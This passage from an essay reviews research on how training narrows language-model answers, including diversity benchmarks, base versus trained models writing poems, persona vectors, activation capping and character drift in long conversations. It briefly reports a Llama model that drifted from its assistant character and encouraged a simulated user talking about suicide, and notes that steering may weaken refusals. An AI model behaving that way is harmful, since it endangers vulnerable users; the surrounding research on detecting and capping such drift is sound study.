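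Schaeffer and colleagues' stronger objection is that the scoring program can rate two answers as similar even if their ideas differ, because answers to the same question share a subject and a format. When they scored pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent still came out above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two or three times as often, so some convergence remains after correcting for this. Neither group asked people the same questions, and people might well write about rivers too, so it is unknown how much of the convergence is specific to machines.

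*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 AI models with only eight people, all from the same university. The researchers drew ten answers from each model and counted how many were different enough that a user who had seen one would gain from seeing the next. GPT-4o, then a leading model from OpenAI, gave 2.88 different answers out of ten, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. The eight people gave more different answers than most of the models. But the study tested only finished models, so it can't show how much of the gap came from training for predictability.

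Its results are also a reason not to treat variety as good in itself. The most varied model was the smallest, a version of Llama with a billion parameters, which gave 6.74 different answers out of ten. Many of those answers were bad, and the model scored slightly lower than GPT-4o on a combined measure of novelty and quality (2.81 against 3.27 out of 10).

The models in these two 2025 studies are all old now, but results from the newer set that Schaeffer and colleagues used suggest that the river metaphor persists.

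### Is the best answer worse?

An operator who wants one outstanding template cares about how good the best candidate is, not how much the candidates vary. The same distinction applies to answers, and it explains several results that seem to contradict each other.

Suppose the quality of a raw model's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and training raises the average to 1 and shrinks the standard deviation to 0.4. Someone who asks once gets a much better answer, on average, from the trained model. But after 13 tries the best answers from the two models are equally good on average, and after 1,000 tries the raw model's best is about 3.2 and the trained model's about 2.3. These numbers are invented, and the comparison only holds if somebody can pick out the best answer.

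A real case shows the same pattern. On a programming test, Think solved 87.7 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, and Instruct solved 81.2 per cent. With 16 attempts at each problem, Instruct solved 98.2 per cent and Think 95.7 per cent, because Think's later attempts tended to repeat its first. On school maths, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the raw model's score by about 24 points and Think's by 0.4, but the raw model still scored lower, at about 80 per cent against Think's 93.

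Narrowness lowers accuracy when the common answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues gave models a test built around popular misconceptions, and every model scored lower when they took a vote among its 16 answers than when they used a single answer.

The best evidence on creative work comes from West and Potts (2025), *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, which compared the raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with versions given different kinds of further training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the raw model spread its answers fairly evenly, while Meta's own trained version chose 7 most of the time. In a game of hide-and-seek against a program that could see the model's probabilities, the larger raw model won 75.5 per cent of rounds, the best of its trained versions won 53 per cent, and a perfectly random player would have won about 86 per cent.

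West and Potts then had the raw model and two trained versions write four-line poems on four everyday subjects. Paid volunteers compared the poems in pairs, judging which was more original, which was more pleasant or which they preferred. Each contest had 15 poems, five from each model.

The raw model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects and the most pleasant on none. If the three models were equally original, a model chosen in advance would write the most original poem on all four subjects only about once in 80 tries. Its winning coffee poem was about adenosine and ended "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!", while a poem from one of the trained models called coffee "a soothing friend". This result directly compares the models' best poems rather than the spread of their poems, and it supports the worry that training for predictability narrows ideas, though with only 20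 poems from each model. Raters gave the raw model's poems the lowest median rank for preference, 10.5 out of 15.

By contrast, *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) counted variety only among answers that met a quality threshold. On that measure, models trained on preferences gave more varied answers than base models.

The invented bell curves show how both findings could hold. If an answer needs a quality of 1 to be acceptable, half of the trained model's answers pass and only 16 per cent of the raw model's. If it needs a quality of 2, about 2.3 per cent of the raw model's answers pass and 0.6 per cent of the trained model's. Training would then help anyone who wants many decent ideas but hurt anyone who wants one brilliant idea and can search through many answers to find it. *PRISM* (2026), which proposes a way to train models that give varied answers on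 request, similarly argues that repeated draws from a narrowed model produce similar answers, so rare but stronger ones become harder to find. The narrowing can also stall later training, because the rewards go to variants of one solution.

Nobody has shown that real quality follows these curves. Training may add some excellent answers that the raw model would almost never produce, in which case the raw model would not overtake the trained one however many times it tried.

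### Keeping the character steady

The variety of a model's answers is separate from its character, which can shift during a single conversation. Researchers study these shifts by examining the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it works. Particular directions in those numbers correspond to traits.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers find such a direction, which they call a persona vector. They average the model's activations while it displays a trait, such as flattery, and subtract the average from when it doesn't. They can then use the vector to detect the trait as the model runs, or add it to the activations to strengthen the trait and subtract it to weaken the trait.

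In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 characters this way in three models, from consultants and reviewers to ghosts and pirates. The characters differed mainly in how fantastical or professional they were, and the default assistant was close to the professional end. In Google's Gemma model, the traits most like the assistant were calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate and conscientious, and the least like it were poetic, petty, zealous, romantic and disorganised. Hanson expects employers to want emulated workers with much the same traits as the assistant.

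The researchers also pushed a base Llama model towards the assistant end and had it complete the sentence "I would describe myself as". Its completions mentioned fewer traits such as creative, curious and open-minded. Because openness is among the best predictors of creativity in people, this is weak evidence for the trade-off that critics of selecting stable minds fear. It is weak because a model that describes itself as creative less often does not necessarily write duller poems, and because the same push on Gemma changed other traits instead, including anxiety and impatience.

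There are good reasons to keep a model near the assistant end of the axis. All three models drifted away from it during long conversations with users in emotional distress or about whether the AI is conscious. In one of these conversations, a Llama model ended up encouraging a simulated user who was talking about suicide. Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, sets a minimum for the reading along the axis. If the minimum is 10, the program raises a reading of 7 to 10 and leaves a reading of 12 unchanged. In a replay of the same conversation with the cap, the model recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

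Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on a set of 1,100 prompts designed to get models to play a bad character. It did not lower scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school maths or emotional intelligence, and some settings raised them slightly.

The researchers didn't test creative writing, where a drawback seems most likely. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among those that moved the models away from the assistant character, so a cap would tend to affect that work. The effect might be mild. A capped model still played a shady information broker when a user asked it to, and the only change was that it stopped giving harmful advice. Ordinary help with writing also kept the models within their normal range.

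Other methods of steering have measurable side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested many of them on two Gemma models, using eleven measures of unwanted change. Stronger steering generally did more damage, though light steering sometimes helped, and no method of altering activations was better overall than telling the model in words how to behave. Researchers have also tried applying persona vectors during training to stop a bad trait from forming. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that they favoured this method because it preserved the model's abilities, but had not checked whether it made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

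A model that stays steady in a short conversation may also drift in a long one. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding sessions of up to 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from ten organisations in much longer sessions and found substantial drift in some of them, mostly in tone and in how they described themselves. Compressing the earlier conversation into a summary did not reliably undo the drift. The study used recorded sessions that the tested models had not produced, so a model's drift in its own work could be larger or smaller.

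### New mathematics from trained models

Heavily trained models have begun to produce new results, which is the plainest objection to the worry that steadiness narrows their ideas. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's report, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the company says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

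If even a fraction of the manuscripts hold up, training for reliability doesn't prevent new ideas in mathematics. We can't tell whether it limits them, because nobody has set a raw model of the same size to work on the same problems. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because a mathematician or a program can recognise a correct proof however odd it looks, while no program can judge a novel that way. A developer can therefore reward odd proofs along with the rest.

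### What a developer can do that an operator can't

A developer who trains a model still has the file of the raw one, so nothing is lost for good, whereas a person who takes lithium can't also go on working without it. The raw model is like an emulation's saved state in that way, but developers can already use it. Raw models are risky because they haven't learned to refuse dangerous requests, and West and Potts say they don't recommend releasing large untested ones to the public. A company could still run one privately to produce drafts.

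Randomness can also vary from task to task. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) raised the temperature, which controls randomness, of a small Llama model from 0.25 to 1.5 as it designed molecules. Variety rose steadily, while the share of valid and suitable molecules stayed fairly level until the temperature reached 1.25 and then fell noticeably. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) similarly found no visible link between temperature and how well a model's creative answers met the task's requirements.

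The lowest temperature setting, which makes a model's output least random, isn't always the steadiest. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that models working with very long documents were most likely to fall into endless repetition at a temperature of 0 and least likely at 1. Some randomness helps a model break out of a loop that it would otherwise repeat forever.

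Temperature alone can't fully restore variety, though. Jiang and colleagues got their similar answers at a temperature of 1, and West and Potts found that adjusting it did not eliminate the trained models' bias toward 7. Changing the prompt seems to work better. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the measured variety of answers by prompting alone, and Zhang and colleagues found that asking for a different answer while the earlier ones are still in the model's context can help.

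A popular version of this is verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for several answers with the probability of each, then draws one according to those probabilities. Most of its advantage may come from asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for as many answers as possible. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 92.8 per cent of the possible answers to simple questions, and verbalized sampling covered 77.6 per cent. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that such simple methods can work because the rarer ideas are still in the model and already turn up now and then without any special request.

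The most useful freedom AI developers have is that they can use one system to produce ideas and another to check them. A person has to make wild suggestions and judge them steadily with one mind, and an operator with emulations would need two templates to separate these tasks. A developer can draw a thousand programs from a raw model at a high temperature, run them all and keep the one that works. The other 999 use some computing time but harm nobody.

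This works only as well as the checker does. Checking a program or a proof is easy and nearly certain, but judging a poem depends on someone's taste, or on a model trained on many people's taste. Jiang and colleagues found that models used as judges agreed less with people on answers that people themselves disagreed about, and people often disagree about original work. In the poetry contests, originality correlated slightly negatively with the raters' preferences (−0.08), while pleasantness correlated positively (0.34). A developer who let those raters choose which poems to keep would have discarded most of the raw model's work, including three of its four winners for originality, or at least ranked a more soothing poem above them.
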